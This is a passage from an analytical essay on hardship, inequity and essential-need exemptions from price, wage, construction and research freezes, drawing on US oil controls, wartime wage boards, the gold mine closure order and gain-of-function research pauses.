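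OHA developed the "Delta-Beacon" standards, named after two of the companies involved, for small refiners that wanted to be excused from buying entitlements. In general, a small refiner could get enough relief to reach its historical profit margin or return on capital, whichever was lower. Schuck thought OHA applied the standards inconsistently, both between companies and to the same company over time.

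The standards also weakened refiners' incentive to cut costs. Suppose a refiner's history entitles it to a profit of $2 million, and it would make $500,000 without help. It receives $1.5 million in relief. If it then cuts its costs by $400,000 a year, its relief will fall by the same amount, and its owners will be no better off. Relief like this can keep a firm in business for years while giving it little reason to improve enough to do without it.

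It is hard to say how many refiners came to depend on relief. VQR's essay on the controls claims that they kept uneconomic refineries open past the time they would ordinarily have closed, and that people built new "tea kettle" refineries that would never have existed without subsidized crude. But it gives no figures, and it attributes this to the "small-refiner bias" built into the program's general rules, which was separate from the exceptions. Schuck suspected that the exceptions also helped the bias last, because small refiners who could get relief case by case put less pressure on Congress to settle on a proper policy.

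A firm that received partial relief could still seek more. In *New England Petroleum v. Federal Energy Admin* (1978), a company that already had an exception went to federal court in New York for a larger one. Exxon joined the case on the government's side, presumably because it did not want to help pay for the larger exception.

In another of Schuck's cases, the department held down the price of Alaskan oil and compensated the producers with a subsidy. Sohio, a big distributor of that oil, used its low costs to increase its gasoline sales in the lower 48 states by 25 percent. Its competitors asked OHA to abolish the subsidy, but OHA had no power to do so and instead ordered Sohio to pay $14 million into an escrow account. Schuck interprets the order as a way of goading the department into writing a rule, which the department did two months later.

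The gasoline shortage of 1979 overwhelmed OHA. Each gas station's monthly allocation depended on how much it had bought in the same month of 1972. By 1979 some neighborhoods had grown and others had shrunk, but the department had left OHA to correct the allocations one station at a time. This worked while gasoline was plentiful. When Iranian supplies stopped, so many stations applied that the backlog rose from 926 cases in January to nearly 10,000 in September.

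Many of those stations must have had good claims, but by then the claims were hardly exceptional. A station that had doubled its sales since 1972 had much the same problem as any other station in a growing suburb, and a newer base year would have helped all of them at once. Schuck concludes that officials who see only the cases that come to them get a distorted picture of the world, and that the rules they build from those cases will also be distorted. ACUS found that OHA concentrated on the troubles of individual firms and gave less attention to the effects on the industry or on consumers.

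In *Administrative Equity*, Aman (1982) compares exceptions with equity in the courts, which lets judges depart from a strict rule to do justice in a particular case. He argues that agencies have developed similar principles. The comparison fits the early oil exceptions quite well, when a firm could plausibly say that the people who wrote the rule hadn't thought of its situation, but it doesn't fit the case of 10,000 gas stations.

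### Bad management and bad timing

The usual objection to hardship relief is that it rewards people for running their businesses badly. Competitors raised it in Schuck's remaining case. Union Oil and Ashland Oil had expanded their refineries without contracting for enough crude oil, and they bought much of what they needed at the day's price on the spot market. When Iranian supplies stopped in 1979, the two companies were short, and OHA gave them relief. Their competitors complained that they had made a bad business decision in pursuit of market share.

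The competitors had a point. A refiner that signs long-term contracts pays for security. It gets little for its money if the government rescues refiners that didn't sign them, and it may not sign them next time. But Union and Ashland might have looked clever if Iran had kept exporting, and an official judging them afterwards will find it hard to tell a foolish risk from a reasonable one that went wrong.

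Hardship relief can also become routine. The Renewable Fuel Standard, a mandate rather than a freeze, requires US refiners to blend biofuels into gasoline and diesel. Small refineries can apply to be excused for "disproportionate economic hardship", and the tests resemble those for relief from a freeze. The 8th Circuit's *Lion Oil Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015) quotes the Department of Energy's conclusion that a refinery must have above-average compliance costs and that these must significantly impair its operations. For a time, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied a harsher test and refused refineries that were not close to shutting down. *Facts About Small Refinery Exemptions*, from the refiners' trade association AFPM, notes that an appeals court ruled against that test in 2017.

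In August 2025 EPA granted 63 petitions in full and 77 in part and denied 28, according to Energy Connects' *Trump EPA Waives Refiners From Biofuel-Blending Mandate* (2025). The petitions went back as far as 2016. *D.C. Circuit Challenge to EPA's Small Refinery Exemption Decisions*, from the law firm Frantz Ward, counts 175 petitions in that round from 38 refineries, an average of between four and five each. The previous administration had denied every petition before it. EPA issued its *August 3, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) a year after the 2025 round, so the petitions have continued. A rule that costs a firm money every year gives it a reason to plead hardship every year, so the petitions don't prove that these refineries would close without relief. The firm may also reasonably start to budget on the assumption that its petitions will succeed.

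The reply to the objection is that a freeze without hardship relief punishes people for an accident of timing. The laundry with the late price review fared worse than its competitors through no fault of its own or special wisdom of theirs. The same is true of a gas station whose neighborhood grew after 1972. Both businesses would have been fine if the government had chosen another date, and it chose the date for its own convenience.

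Each argument is right about different applicants. The laundry's price is low because of the date of the freeze, but the machine was the owner's decision. An official can therefore raise the laundry's ceiling once, to the $1.06 that its competitors charge, and leave the owner to pay for the machine. If the owner later cuts costs, the laundry keeps the savings, because the new ceiling doesn't depend on its profits. The Delta-Beacon standards, by contrast, tied relief to a refiner's profits. They could therefore compensate a refiner for a bad decision as easily as for an unlucky freeze date, and the refiner had to keep its profits low to remain eligible.

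Correcting the starting point won't help everyone. *Bonnaffons v. United States Dept. of Energy* (1980) recounts that the cost of crude oil rose for all of Puerto Rico's distributors in early 1979. Shell's company there told OHA that it could not spread the increase as widely as its main competitors could. The company had apparently been competitive until then, so its trouble came from how the rules worked as costs changed. Officials can refuse most such claims without putting many firms out of business if a freeze lasts a few months, but probably not if it lasts for years. They will then have to keep reviewing the same firms or change the rules.

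### The legal pressure for a hardship route

A building moratorium affects landowners unequally. Suppose a town stops issuing building permits for a year. One owner plans to build a retirement home in ten years and loses almost nothing. Another has already hired a contractor and pays $3,000 a month on a construction loan, but applied for a permit a week too late. If the second owner sues, a court may have to decide whether the town has in effect taken the land, because the US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take.

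In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners argued before the US Supreme Court that a ban on all use of their land was automatically a taking, even if it was temporary. The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, from 1981 to 1984, while it wrote a plan for the area.

The court disagreed by six votes to three. It feared that if every delay required compensation, governments would either rush their planning or give it up. But it did not rule out that a temporary ban could be a taking. It said judges should look at the circumstances of each case, including how much the owner has lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. The court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism, though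 it set no fixed limit. The Tahoe owners lost because they had relied only on the automatic rule. They might have struggled under the case-by-case approach too, since the trial judge had found that people in the area owned a lot for an average of 25 years before building on it.

*Tahoe-Sierra* gives a town a good reason to include a hardship clause in a moratorium, though it does not require one. If the outcome of a lawsuit depends on how badly the moratorium hurts the owner who sues, the town's greatest risk comes from the few owners it hurts most. By letting the owner with the construction loan go ahead, the town allows one more house and avoids the lawsuit it is most likely to lose. A hardship clause also helps the town against other owners, because federal courts generally expect an owner to have asked for any available variance before claiming that a regulation has taken the property.

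Governments that freeze prices face less pressure of this kind. In *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944), a case about a Georgia landlord's rents, the Supreme Court held that wartime controls did not have to guarantee each landlord a fair return. Because the ruling concerned a country at war, it gives less protection to a peacetime freeze like Nixon's.

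## Inequity: relief for those who fell behind others

Nixon's officials gave almost no weight to claims of inequity, but earlier controllers had spent much of their time on them. Workers can claim inequity without being poor, even if the freeze has harmed them only by leaving them behind a group they used to keep pace with. An official can judge a hardship claim mainly from the applicant's accounts, but judging an inequity claim requires comparing what two groups earn now and what they earned in the past.

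Sellers can claim inequity too. The laundry with the late price review could have complained that its competitors charged more, even if it had plenty of money. But most disputes have been over wages, because workers compare their pay with many other groups' pay.

When an official raises the pay of one group of workers, every group that compares itself with them becomes worse off by comparison, whereas letting one failing laundry charge more does not bring any other laundry closer to failing.

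### How one claim leads to the next

Suppose delivery drivers and bus drivers in a town both earn $20 an hour, and bus mechanics earn $22. Two weeks before a freeze, the delivery drivers get a raise to $21.50. The bus drivers expected the same raise a month later, but the freeze blocks it. They point out that the two jobs have always paid the same. An official agrees and raises their pay to $21.50.

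The mechanics are now only 50 cents ahead of the bus drivers instead of $2. They trained for years to earn that $2, and their claim to a raise is as good as the drivers' was. The official raises their pay to $23.50.

The old pay relationships are now back, and all three groups earn $1.50 more than before. If everyone thinks those relationships were right, the claims stop, at least within this town. But relief has extended one group's early raise to two others whose pay the freeze was supposed to hold.

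But the delivery drivers may have wanted their raise because they thought $2 was too far behind the mechanics. The gap was only 50 cents for a few weeks, and now it is $2 again. They can truthfully say that it was 50 cents on the day the freeze began. The bus drivers want the same pay as the delivery drivers, the mechanics want $2 more than the bus drivers, and the delivery drivers want to be within 50 cents of the mechanics. No set of wages can satisfy all of them. An official who grants each claim in turn will keep raising everybody's pay for as long as the freeze lasts.

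The official could refuse the delivery drivers because a two-week gap is hardly a custom. That seems reasonable, but the official then needs a rule about which date shows the proper relationship, and any date will suit some groups better than others.

### The Little Steel formula

President Franklin Roosevelt set up the National War Labor Board in January 1942 to settle labor disputes, after the unions had agreed not to strike during the war. Its members came from unions, employers and the public. In April Roosevelt told Congress that wages should generally stay at existing scales, with "due consideration to inequalities" and to workers whose pay was too low for a decent living. In July the Board had to decide whether to grant a raise of a dollar a day to workers at several of the smaller steel companies, known as Little Steel.

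In the National War Labor Board's *Wage Report to the President on the Wartime Relationship of Wages* (1945), the Board's public members explained why it chose a single catch-up for workers whose wages had lagged. Freezing all wages would also have frozen any injustices left by the last round of raises, and the Board expected that if wages were tied to the cost of living, each round of raises would push prices up again. Between January 1941 and May 1942 the cost of living had risen by about 15 percent, and nearly two-thirds of manufacturing workers had already received raises of that size. The Little Steel formula let the rest catch up to 15 percent, after which nobody would get a general raise on account of living costs.

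In the Board's own example, a group of workers averaged $1.00 an hour in January 1941 and had since received a general raise of 5 cents. The formula allowed them another 10 cents. Everyone in the group got the same 10 cents, which was worth 14 percent to someone who earned 70 cents and 8 percent to someone who earned $1.25. This preserved the differences in cents between jobs in the same plant, but not between plants. A plant that averaged 60 cents could raise wages by 9 cents and one that averaged $1.20 could raise them by 18 cents, which would widen the gap between them from 60 cents to 69.

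The formula limited each group's raises to a fixed percentage of its own pay in January 1941, so the steelworkers' raise did not entitle any other group to more. Under such a rule, the bus drivers and mechanics could each have used up their allowance without giving the other a new claim.

### The power to correct inequalities

A group that had already received its 15 percent could still ask the Board to correct an "inequality" between its wages and those of other workers. At first this mattered only in disputes, because employers could still raise wages voluntarily, and many did. In October 1942 Congress passed the Stabilization Act, and Roosevelt ordered that almost no employer could change a wage rate without the Board's approval. The Board now also had to rule on agreed raises, for about 25 million employees.

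It avoided some of this work by exempting whole classes of raises. By the end of 1944, employers with eight or fewer workers could raise wages without approval. Larger employers needed no approval to raise wages to 50 cents an hour or less, or to raise women's pay to match men's. They could also promote people and give merit raises within established limits.

In November 1942 the Board announced that it would correct only "manifest injustices" that arose from unusual and unreasonable differences in pay, and would leave alone differences that were normal in American industry. The distinction was sensible, but nearly every group considers the pay gap it wants to be normal.

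By early 1943 most groups had used up their allowance under the Little Steel formula, and food prices were still rising. The American Federation of Labor asked the Board to raise the formula's 15 percent limit, and the Board refused by eight votes to four. Meanwhile it had granted substantial general raises in several important cases to correct inequalities between plants in the same industry or area. Some unions probably cited inequality because they could no longer use the cost of living to justify a raise. The administration worried that the raises were spreading.

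### The order of April 1943 and the wage brackets

On April 8, 1943, Roosevelt took away the Board's power to correct inequalities between plants. The Board could still grant raises due under the Little Steel formula and raise substandard wages. Employers could still promote workers and reclassify jobs if this did not noticeably raise the cost of production. In a statement that day, included in the American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 9328*, Roosevelt said the government could hold the line only if it stopped looking for reasons to relax it in one place or another.

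The order gives a better argument. It aimed to prevent increases that undermined stabilization "however justifiable if viewed apart from their effect upon the economy". On this view, the bus drivers may be entirely right that they fell behind the delivery drivers, and an official should still refuse them an increase because of the mechanics.

Five days later, two Federal Reserve economists, Krost and Williams (1943), wrote in a memo titled *Effects of "Hold the Line" Executive Order* that the chances of keeping wages frozen so rigidly were "extremely small". But they thought the order might help the government through its immediate problem, a claim by the coal miners that threatened to break the Little Steel formula.

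They were right that the order was rigid. The Board soon decided that war production would suffer seriously if it stopped correcting the worst gaps between plants, and it raised the matter with the Director of Economic Stabilization. On May 12, less than five weeks after the order, he restored part of the Board's power to correct them.

Under the new system, the Board's regional offices worked out a *bracket*, the range of rates they considered "sound and tested", for each occupation in each local labor market. An employer who paid less than the bottom of the bracket could raise wages to that level, but almost never further.

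Suppose the bracket for machinists in a city runs from 95 cents to $1.10. A shop that pays 80 cents can go up to 95. A shop that pays 97 cents can't give a raise, even though another shop pays $1.10. The raise from 80 to 95 cents leaves the bottom of the bracket where it was, so it gives machinists at other shops no claim to a raise. But the machinists on 97 cents stay 13 cents behind for as long as the system lasts, and they have no way under the rules to contest it.

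The brackets seem to have affected pay long after the war. Vickers and Ziebarth (2021) compared them with census data from 1960 to 2000 and found that higher brackets were associated with greater income inequality within occupations.

Pay gaps within a single plant needed a different remedy. When the Board raised a plant's lowest wages, it usually had to raise pay for the jobs just above them too, and the rules allowed enough of an increase to keep a minimum difference between closely related jobs. The Board also found that correcting rates one grievance at a time "simply creates more claims of inequities and more disputes". It preferred the employer and the union to describe every job, rank the jobs by skill, and agree on a new pay schedule that would stay fixed until the contract ended. This usually added little to the payroll, and the Board even thought it often reduced production costs,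 because people worked better when they no longer resented their coworkers.

That approach suits the bus drivers and mechanics, who share an employer. It does less for the delivery drivers, who work for someone else and were not party to the agreement.

### What happened to wages

The National War Labor Board reports these increases for manufacturing workers and for the cost of living. The hourly earnings figures exclude overtime and the effect of workers moving into better-paid war industries.

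| Period | Basic wage rates | Hourly earnings | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1941 to October 1942 | 15.0% | 21.5% | 20.5% |
| October 1942 to October 1944 | 3.2% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

Once the Board controlled all wage changes, basic rates rose much more slowly. Of the 25 million employees under its control, in manufacturing and elsewhere, about 12.3 million got an increase in their basic rates in those two years, averaging 6 cents an hour. The rest, about half, got none, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every raise sets off another as workers compare their pay. The raises also rarely led to claims for higher prices, as employers asked for price relief in only 1.6 percent of the voluntary raises that the Board and its regional offices approved.

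Hourly earnings, however, rose almost four times as fast as basic rates. Employers were desperate for workers, and because the Board held basic rates firmly, some of the pressure to raise them led instead to earlier promotions and more merit raises. Longer production runs also helped workers on piece rates. Many workers who had no hope of an inequality ruling must have caught up in these ways without applying for one.

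The table can't separate the effects of the April order and the brackets, and its figures come from people who were defending their own policy. Union representatives had argued that living costs had risen 43 percent by the end of 1943, when the official index showed a rise of about 23.5 percent. If the unions were right, the table makes the Board look much more successful than it was.

The unions could also compare their members with workers elsewhere, who did much better. A separate board handled wages in the building trades, and Time magazine reported that it had let some rise by more than 60 percent since January 1941.

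### The freeze of January 1951

After the Korean War began in June 1950, American prices and wages rose quickly but unevenly. *The Problem of Coordinating Price and Wage Programs in 1950-1953* (Kaufmann, 1954) describes the attempt to control them. Kaufmann took part in it as a government economist. Most union contracts that year brought raises of 5 to 8 percent. Workers in steel, coal, aluminum and a few other industries got at least 10 percent. Perhaps half of all wage and salary workers had no general raise.

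In December a joint committee of unions gave President Harry Truman a list of inequities that any controls should allow for. It covered workers whose contracts had expired at the wrong time, workers in newly unionized industries, plants and areas that paid less than others, and companies whose wages had lagged behind their prosperity. Almost any worker could probably have qualified under one of these categories. Kaufmann concludes that the unions wanted approval for all existing contracts and every "reasonable" demand.

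Alan Valentine, the first head of the Economic Stabilization Agency, doubted that his small staff could run a general freeze. He pictured people with inequities to correct lining up from his office to the Capitol "and around a few blocks". His successor, Eric Johnston, imposed the freeze anyway in late January 1951. Johnston had to sign the wage order himself because neither the union nor the employer members of the Wage Stabilization Board wanted to be seen voting for it.

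Everybody involved expected to correct the inequities quickly. On February 27, about a month into the freeze, Johnston approved a catch-up formula that let employers raise wages to 10 percent above their January 1950 level without seeking approval. If three groups all earned $1.50 in January 1950, but earned $1.65, $1.60 and $1.50 by the time of the freeze, the formula would allow them raises of nothing, 5 cents and 15 cents. All three could then earn $1.65.

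Like the Little Steel formula, the 10 percent allowance of 1951 measured each group against a fixed date, but far more workers could benefit from it. In 1942 the Board had chosen a percentage that most workers had already received, so only a minority could claim. The 10 percent was roughly what the leading groups had won, and Kaufmann puts those groups at no more than about two million workers, so most other employees could move up. Officials also meant the allowance to cover price increases they expected by the summer, so it did more than correct past gaps. Kaufmann points out that any such limit is a ceiling for the leaders but tends to become a "government sponsored goal" for everyone else.

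Wages also kept rising for the workers who were already ahead. About 1.5 million workers had *escalator clauses*, which raised their pay automatically with the cost of living. Johnston let these clauses operate until the end of June, even where they took wages past the limit. The coal miners had reached a new agreement just before the freeze, which made it awkward to refuse raises to workers in textiles, meatpacking, railroads and shipyards. Unions also compared themselves with farmers, because the law let many farm prices rise with farmers' costs. In Kaufmann's view, if a government treats some groups more leniently than others, appeals to equity will push it toward treating everyone as leniently as the most favored group. Excluding farm prices at the start of a freeze can therefore lead people outside farming to claim inequity.

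The unions did not accept the formula. Their members of the Board had asked for 12 percent and walked out. On February 28 the unions withdrew from all the government's mobilization agencies. Kaufmann doubts that the two percentage points they were denied explain the withdrawal, because the unions also felt shut out of decisions and wanted the Board to answer directly to the president. They returned in April, after the government gave a reorganized Board some power to settle disputes.

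Johnston asked for rules on *tandem* adjustments, where one group's raises customarily follow another's. He told a meeting in March 1951 that "nearly every group wants everybody else to be controlled". The American pay standards of 1978–80 contained a tandem exception.

### Construction in 1971

A plumber can compare his pay with that of electricians on the same site and plumbers in the next town. In 1970, nearly 700,000 union construction workers negotiated contracts that raised pay and benefits by an average of 19.6 percent in the first year, despite high unemployment in the trade.

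In March 1971, months before the general freeze, Nixon set up a committee of union, employer and public members to review every new union contract in the industry. According to the Economic Report of the President, ordinary raises had to be in line with productivity and living costs, and could not exceed the typical settlement of 1961 to 1968. But the committee could allow "equity adjustments" to "restore traditional relationships" between crafts in one place or within a craft across neighboring places.

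In principle this could lead to an endless chain of raises, since almost every craft in the country has a neighbor in both directions. As a safeguard, one committee saw all of the agreements, helped by boards of union and employer representatives from each trade who knew which relationships were traditional. If the plumbers in one town asked for a raise to match the electricians, the committee could consider what plumbers in the next town would then ask for. It could also spread an adjustment over the life of a contract.

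The committee reviewed more than 1,500 agreements and declined to approve more than a fifth of them as first submitted, sending some back to the trade boards for renegotiation. First-year increases averaged about 11 percent in agreements settled and approved in the second and third quarters of 1971, down from about 19 percent the year before. There were also fewer strikes.

It is hard to know how much of this large fall to credit to the committee. The average leaves out agreements the committee had not yet approved, which may well have been the most expensive. High unemployment might have brought settlements down anyway. And 11 percent was still about three times the rate of consumer price inflation. The administration did not report how much of the 11 percent came from equity adjustments, so it is unclear whether the committee limited them to a few real anomalies or most contracts included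 them.

### The British miners as a special case

Edward Heath's Conservative government froze British pay and prices in November 1972, and in 1973 it created a Pay Board to enforce the limits that followed. From November 1973 the basic limit on pay rises was 7 percent or £2.25 a week, whichever was more, with further increases allowed for things like working unsocial hours. The coal miners wanted far more. They argued that their pay had fallen behind that of other industrial workers, and that their work was dirty, dangerous and, because the price of oil had just risen steeply, much more valuable than before.

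The miners banned overtime in November. To save electricity, the government put much of industry on a three-day week from January 1974. It did not want to break its limit for the miners because it expected other unions to demand the same.

The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, then made an unusual offer. If the government let the miners have a special settlement, other unions would not cite it in their own negotiations. Ministers doubted that the federation could hold its members to this and turned the offer down, even though the alternative was a national coal strike. Their doubt was reasonable, since each union negotiated for itself and its members had made no such promise.

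In a January report on pay relativities, the Pay Board proposed a standing procedure for deciding which groups deserved to improve their position relative to others. This would have put competing claims in front of one body, as the American construction committee did, but the proposal came too late to settle the miners' dispute. The miners voted to strike, and Heath called an election for February 28 and referred their claim to the Pay Board. During the campaign it emerged that the usual figures had overstated miners' pay relative to manufacturing wages.

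Heath lost his majority. The new Labour government settled with the miners within days, far above the old limit, and abolished the Pay Board that summer. Pay then rose rapidly across the economy. This is poor evidence of the flood of claims that Heath had feared, because many workers had agreements that raised their pay automatically with prices, which were rising fast. The statutory limits were also ending, so workers no longer needed to be a special case.

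### Refusing comparisons

Roosevelt's argument for refusing is strongest when officials judge each claim by itself against the latest raise someone else has received, because they then have no principled place to stop. The delivery drivers, bus drivers and mechanics could keep bringing claims indefinitely without any greed or dishonesty. As happened in 1951, groups will also look well outside their own trade for comparisons that help them.

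But the argument is often wrong to treat the comparison as little more than a bargaining tactic. If mechanics earn only 50 cents more than drivers, fewer people will train as mechanics, and some who have trained will leave. Employers in the Second World War used promotions and merit raises to get around the controls, so they evidently thought some differences were worth paying for. Although the War Labor Board had every reason to want fewer claims, it told the administration after a few weeks of near-total refusal that war production needed some of the gaps closed.

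The strikes are less conclusive evidence than they seem. Hedlund (1994) reports in *The Most Hated Man in America* that by May 1943 strikes were "rampant", especially in coal, and more than a million railroad workers were threatening to walk out. But he traces the unrest to the Little Steel limit on general raises, so the unions might have been just as angry if the Board had kept its full power over inequalities. The British miners also had unusually strong bargaining power in the winter of 1973–74, and they might have used it regardless of the Pay Board's rules on relativities.

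A government can accept that pay comparisons matter without promising to restore every gap. The Little Steel formula and the brackets both did this fairly well, because they set the standard in advance and did not move it when somebody got a raise. A mechanic whose pay lead has shrunk can wait for a 90-day freeze to end, but over several years a fixed standard becomes outdated. Jobs change, some towns run short of mechanics, and a pay relationship that was traditional in 1941 may no longer suit anyone. Officials then have to update the standard periodically for everyone at once, or employers will adjust pay themselves through promotions.

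## Essential need: relief for work the public cannot do without

If a laundry that washes hospital linen closes during a freeze, the owner loses a business and the hospitals may run out of clean sheets within days. A hardship claim concerns the owner, whereas a claim of essential need concerns only the patients. The essential-need claim succeeds if and only if no other laundry can take over the linen. The owner's hardship is irrelevant, so even a rich owner who wants to close only because the frozen price makes the work hardly worth doing would qualify.

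The owner's mistakes also matter much less, because the patients need sheets even if the owner was wrong to buy an oversized machine. But officials only have to keep the sheets coming until the freeze ends or the hospitals find another laundry, so they have no reason to restore the laundry's old profit.

Almost every business can point to customers who would miss it, so officials need a stricter test than benefit to other people.

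### Useful, important and urgent

Suppose a town stops all construction for six months, starting in January. One builder asks to finish a café, another to start a school, and a hospital to replace its boiler house because the boilers have just failed. The café is useful and the school is important, but only the boiler house can't wait until July.

The school may well be worth more to the town than the boiler house, but the freeze would only delay it. If the school will last 50 years, the town would lose about 1 percent of its use to a six-month delay, or 2 percent if the school misses the start of a school year. Delaying the boiler house would leave the hospital without heating in winter, and restoring the heating in summer would not make up for that.

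Importance would be a sensible test for exemptions from a permanent ban, because a town refused a new school would never get it. A temporary freeze only delays the school, so the better test is whether the project can wait. If officials exempt projects for their importance, they will exempt most of the ones people care about and hold back mainly minor ones, such as cafés. They have to reconsider whether a project can wait each time they extend the freeze, because a school that can wait six months may not be able to wait three years if the old one is already overcrowded.

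Congress wrote a strict version of this test into a 1941 law that let the president seize private property for defense. Laramore (1956), dissenting in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, summarized its conditions. The need had to be essential and immediate, there had to be no other source of supply, and the government had to have tried every other way of getting the property. The law restrained the government and did not grant relief from a freeze, but its conditions on time and substitutes apply equally well to the laundry.

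### Stopping construction in 1942

On April 9, 1942, the War Production Board, which directed American wartime industry, issued Order L-41 to stop construction that the war effort didn't need. An earlier order had only denied builders priority in buying scarce materials. *National Lumber Manufacturers Association Offers Sidelights on New Building Limitation Order* explains that builders could still go ahead if they could manage without priority. Under L-41, they needed permission to start.

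The Board aimed the order at projects that were "not essential, directly or indirectly" to winning the war, a phrase that appears in *H. R. Northup Comments on Conservation Order No. L-41*. Northup, who ran the lumber dealers' association, reassured its members that the order did not "stop building". He had a point, because "indirectly" could cover a great deal, such as a grocery that feeds workers at a nearby bomber factory.

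According to *WPB Issues Interpretations of Construction Control Order*, small projects needed no permission within 12-month limits of $500 for residential work, $1,000 for farm buildings and $5,000 for commercial and most other construction. A farmer therefore couldn't build an $1,800 barn without permission by splitting it into two $900 halves in the same year. Work that the Board had authorized did not count toward the limit, so a family with permission to add a bedroom could still spend a few hundred dollars on the porch without asking again.

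The rules for buildings destroyed by fire or flood came closest to basing exemptions on urgency. People did not need permission to restore a house destroyed after 1941. Farmers at first had to apply before rebuilding a barn, but the Board later let them start once the Department of Agriculture found that the barn was needed immediately for the farm program. Factory owners could rebuild at once if the war effort or public health or safety required it, but they had to send the Board a telegram within five days and a full application within the following two weeks.

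This let officials review the claim while the work went on. A review that took weeks, as under the price controls of the 1970s, would be far too slow for an applicant whose case is that the work can't wait.

Time reported that for some 18 months L-41 had kept builders from putting up any house that cost more than $8,000. It is hard to know how much construction the order prevented, because builders were short of materials and workers and would have abandoned many projects anyway. The order was also hard to end. When the war ended, the Board promised to drop it, but the Office of Price Administration fought to keep a limit of $8,000, or $12,000 at most, almost certainly for some reason other than saving lumber for the war.

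### Closing the gold mines

In October 1942 the Board went further and closed the entire gold mining industry with order L-208. Officials hoped the miners would move to the copper mines, which by July were short of about 3,000 workers. Shells, aircraft and communications equipment all needed copper. Time welcomed the order as the end of "100% nonsense", because the government bought the gold only to bury it again at Fort Knox.

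The Board decided in advance which mines were essential. Under the order, which Burton reproduced in the Supreme Court's 1958 opinion, a gold-producing mine was nonessential if it lacked a serial number for buying supplies. *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (Littleton, 1956), a lower-court ruling in the same case, explains that the Board had revoked those numbers in March for mines that got more than 30 percent of the value of their output from gold. More than 200 mines never got their numbers back.

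A percentage threshold like this is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how badly anyone needs the other 70 percent. A mine could fail to meet it and still produce a lot of copper.

The smallest mines were exempt. A mine that had dug no more than 1,200 tons of ore from underground veins in 1941 could continue at up to 100 tons a month. Other mines had to stop breaking new ore within a week and stop nearly everything else within 60 days. Owners could appeal if the order caused them "exceptional and unreasonable hardship", but the appeal clause did not mention the public's need for what the mine produced.

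In practice the Board did consider that need. *Order L-208* (McKinney, 2018) describes how smelters used some gold ores as a flux to help process copper and other metals. Mines that supplied these ores, such as Lava Cap in California, stayed open until the smelters had more flux than they could use. The exemption ended when the need did, which is how relief for an essential need should work.

At the nearby Empire mine, men continued to dig for tungsten. The Board also exempted mines whose other metals were worth more to the war than the supplies they consumed, and mines that could find workers without taking any from war industries. It granted the latter exemption mainly because letting those mines operate would not harm the war effort, rather than because their output was needed.

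Errol MacBoyle, who owned the Idaho Maryland mine, made a different argument to a Senate subcommittee. He said the country would badly need gold after the war to recover from its enormous spending. He may have been right about the importance of gold, but by his own account the country could wait for it until the war was over, provided the mines stayed in working order.

The order did little to help copper mining. Wilbur Nelson, who headed the Board's mining branch, estimated from spot checks that 497 gold miners had moved to mines producing strategic metals. The War Manpower Commission estimated 1,156. Littleton found that no more than 100 had gone to other mines and stayed for a year.

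Nelson had opposed closing the mines abruptly because he expected the miners to go to aircraft plants and shipyards instead. MacBoyle reported that the miners left in his district averaged about 46 years old and owned homes there, and no agency had the power to make them move. Within a month of the order, an army construction project in Colorado released 7,000 workers 20 miles from a copper mine that was short of men. Many had mining experience, but few took jobs in copper.

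A government can be right that an activity is nonessential and still gain little by stopping it if the people and machines don't move to essential work. The Board had no way to make sure that they moved.

The War Department had insisted on closing the mines partly as a symbol. Its undersecretary wrote that the decision would show "whether we mean business" about war production. The army was also reluctant to release soldiers to mine copper while other men mined gold. A year later, the Board itself evaluated the order and found the benefits small compared with the distress it had caused.

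The Board nevertheless kept the order until June 30, 1945. One of its advisers, Gustav Peck, had doubted the need for it from the start, but he argued that reopening the gold mines would tempt hundreds of miners to leave war work and go home. He recommended keeping the order and being generous with appeals. McKinney describes several such exceptions, whereas Littleton stressed that the ban had stayed in place despite numerous appeals. The two accounts are compatible, since the Board could exempt individual mines without lifting the ban.

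Littleton ruled that the government owed the owners compensation. The Supreme Court reversed him because it considered the order a reasonable wartime regulation, though Burton conceded that the number of miners who had moved was "disappointingly small". The government could therefore close a lawful industry as nonessential for two and a half years without compensating the owners or showing that the closure had worked.

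### Pausing virus experiments

*Gain-of-function* experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between animals, usually to learn how it might become more dangerous in nature. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused some of this work in 2012 and 2013. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.

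The pause on funding for certain gain-of-function research did not cover ordinary testing of natural viruses, unless scientists could expect the tests to make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research.

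The word "urgently" matters because most virus research has some value for public health. According to Scientific American, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and critic of these experiments, wanted officials to ask instead whether a study's contribution to public health could justify both its risk and the use of money that could pay for safer research. That is a good test for the permanent policy the pause was meant to prepare, but not for exemptions from the pause, because a study could easily pass it and still be able to wait a year.

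The pause stopped 21 projects, by NIH's count, and the agency later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. That was nearly half, a much higher proportion than under the 1971 price freeze. But NIH had few projects to examine, and MERS was killing people at the time. Ordinary laboratory mice don't catch it, so scientists wanted to adapt either the virus or the mice to test vaccines and treatments.

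Adapting a virus to mice makes it more harmful to a mammal, so the pause covered this work even if the virus became no more dangerous to people. Some of the exceptions probably corrected for a definition that was too broad. If the government had excluded such work from the start, NIH would have made fewer exceptions, and the exemption rate would have been much lower.

The pause also lasted longer than people expected. The government's advisers were supposed to finish their work within about a year, but the pause did not end until December 2017. An experiment that could wait until late 2015 might have become urgent by 2017, especially if a disease was spreading in the meantime.

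In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered another suspension of federally funded gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy. It covered dangerous work on any infectious agent or toxin, while the 2014 pause had covered only three kinds of virus. Agency heads could still make exceptions but had to report them to the White House science office for review. The order did not repeat the 2014 requirement that the research be urgently necessary, so the office could check exceptions but had no clear standard for judging them.

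### Federal hiring freezes

A hiring freeze stops an agency from replacing people who leave, whatever their jobs were, so it can interrupt urgent work without anyone deciding that the work should stop.

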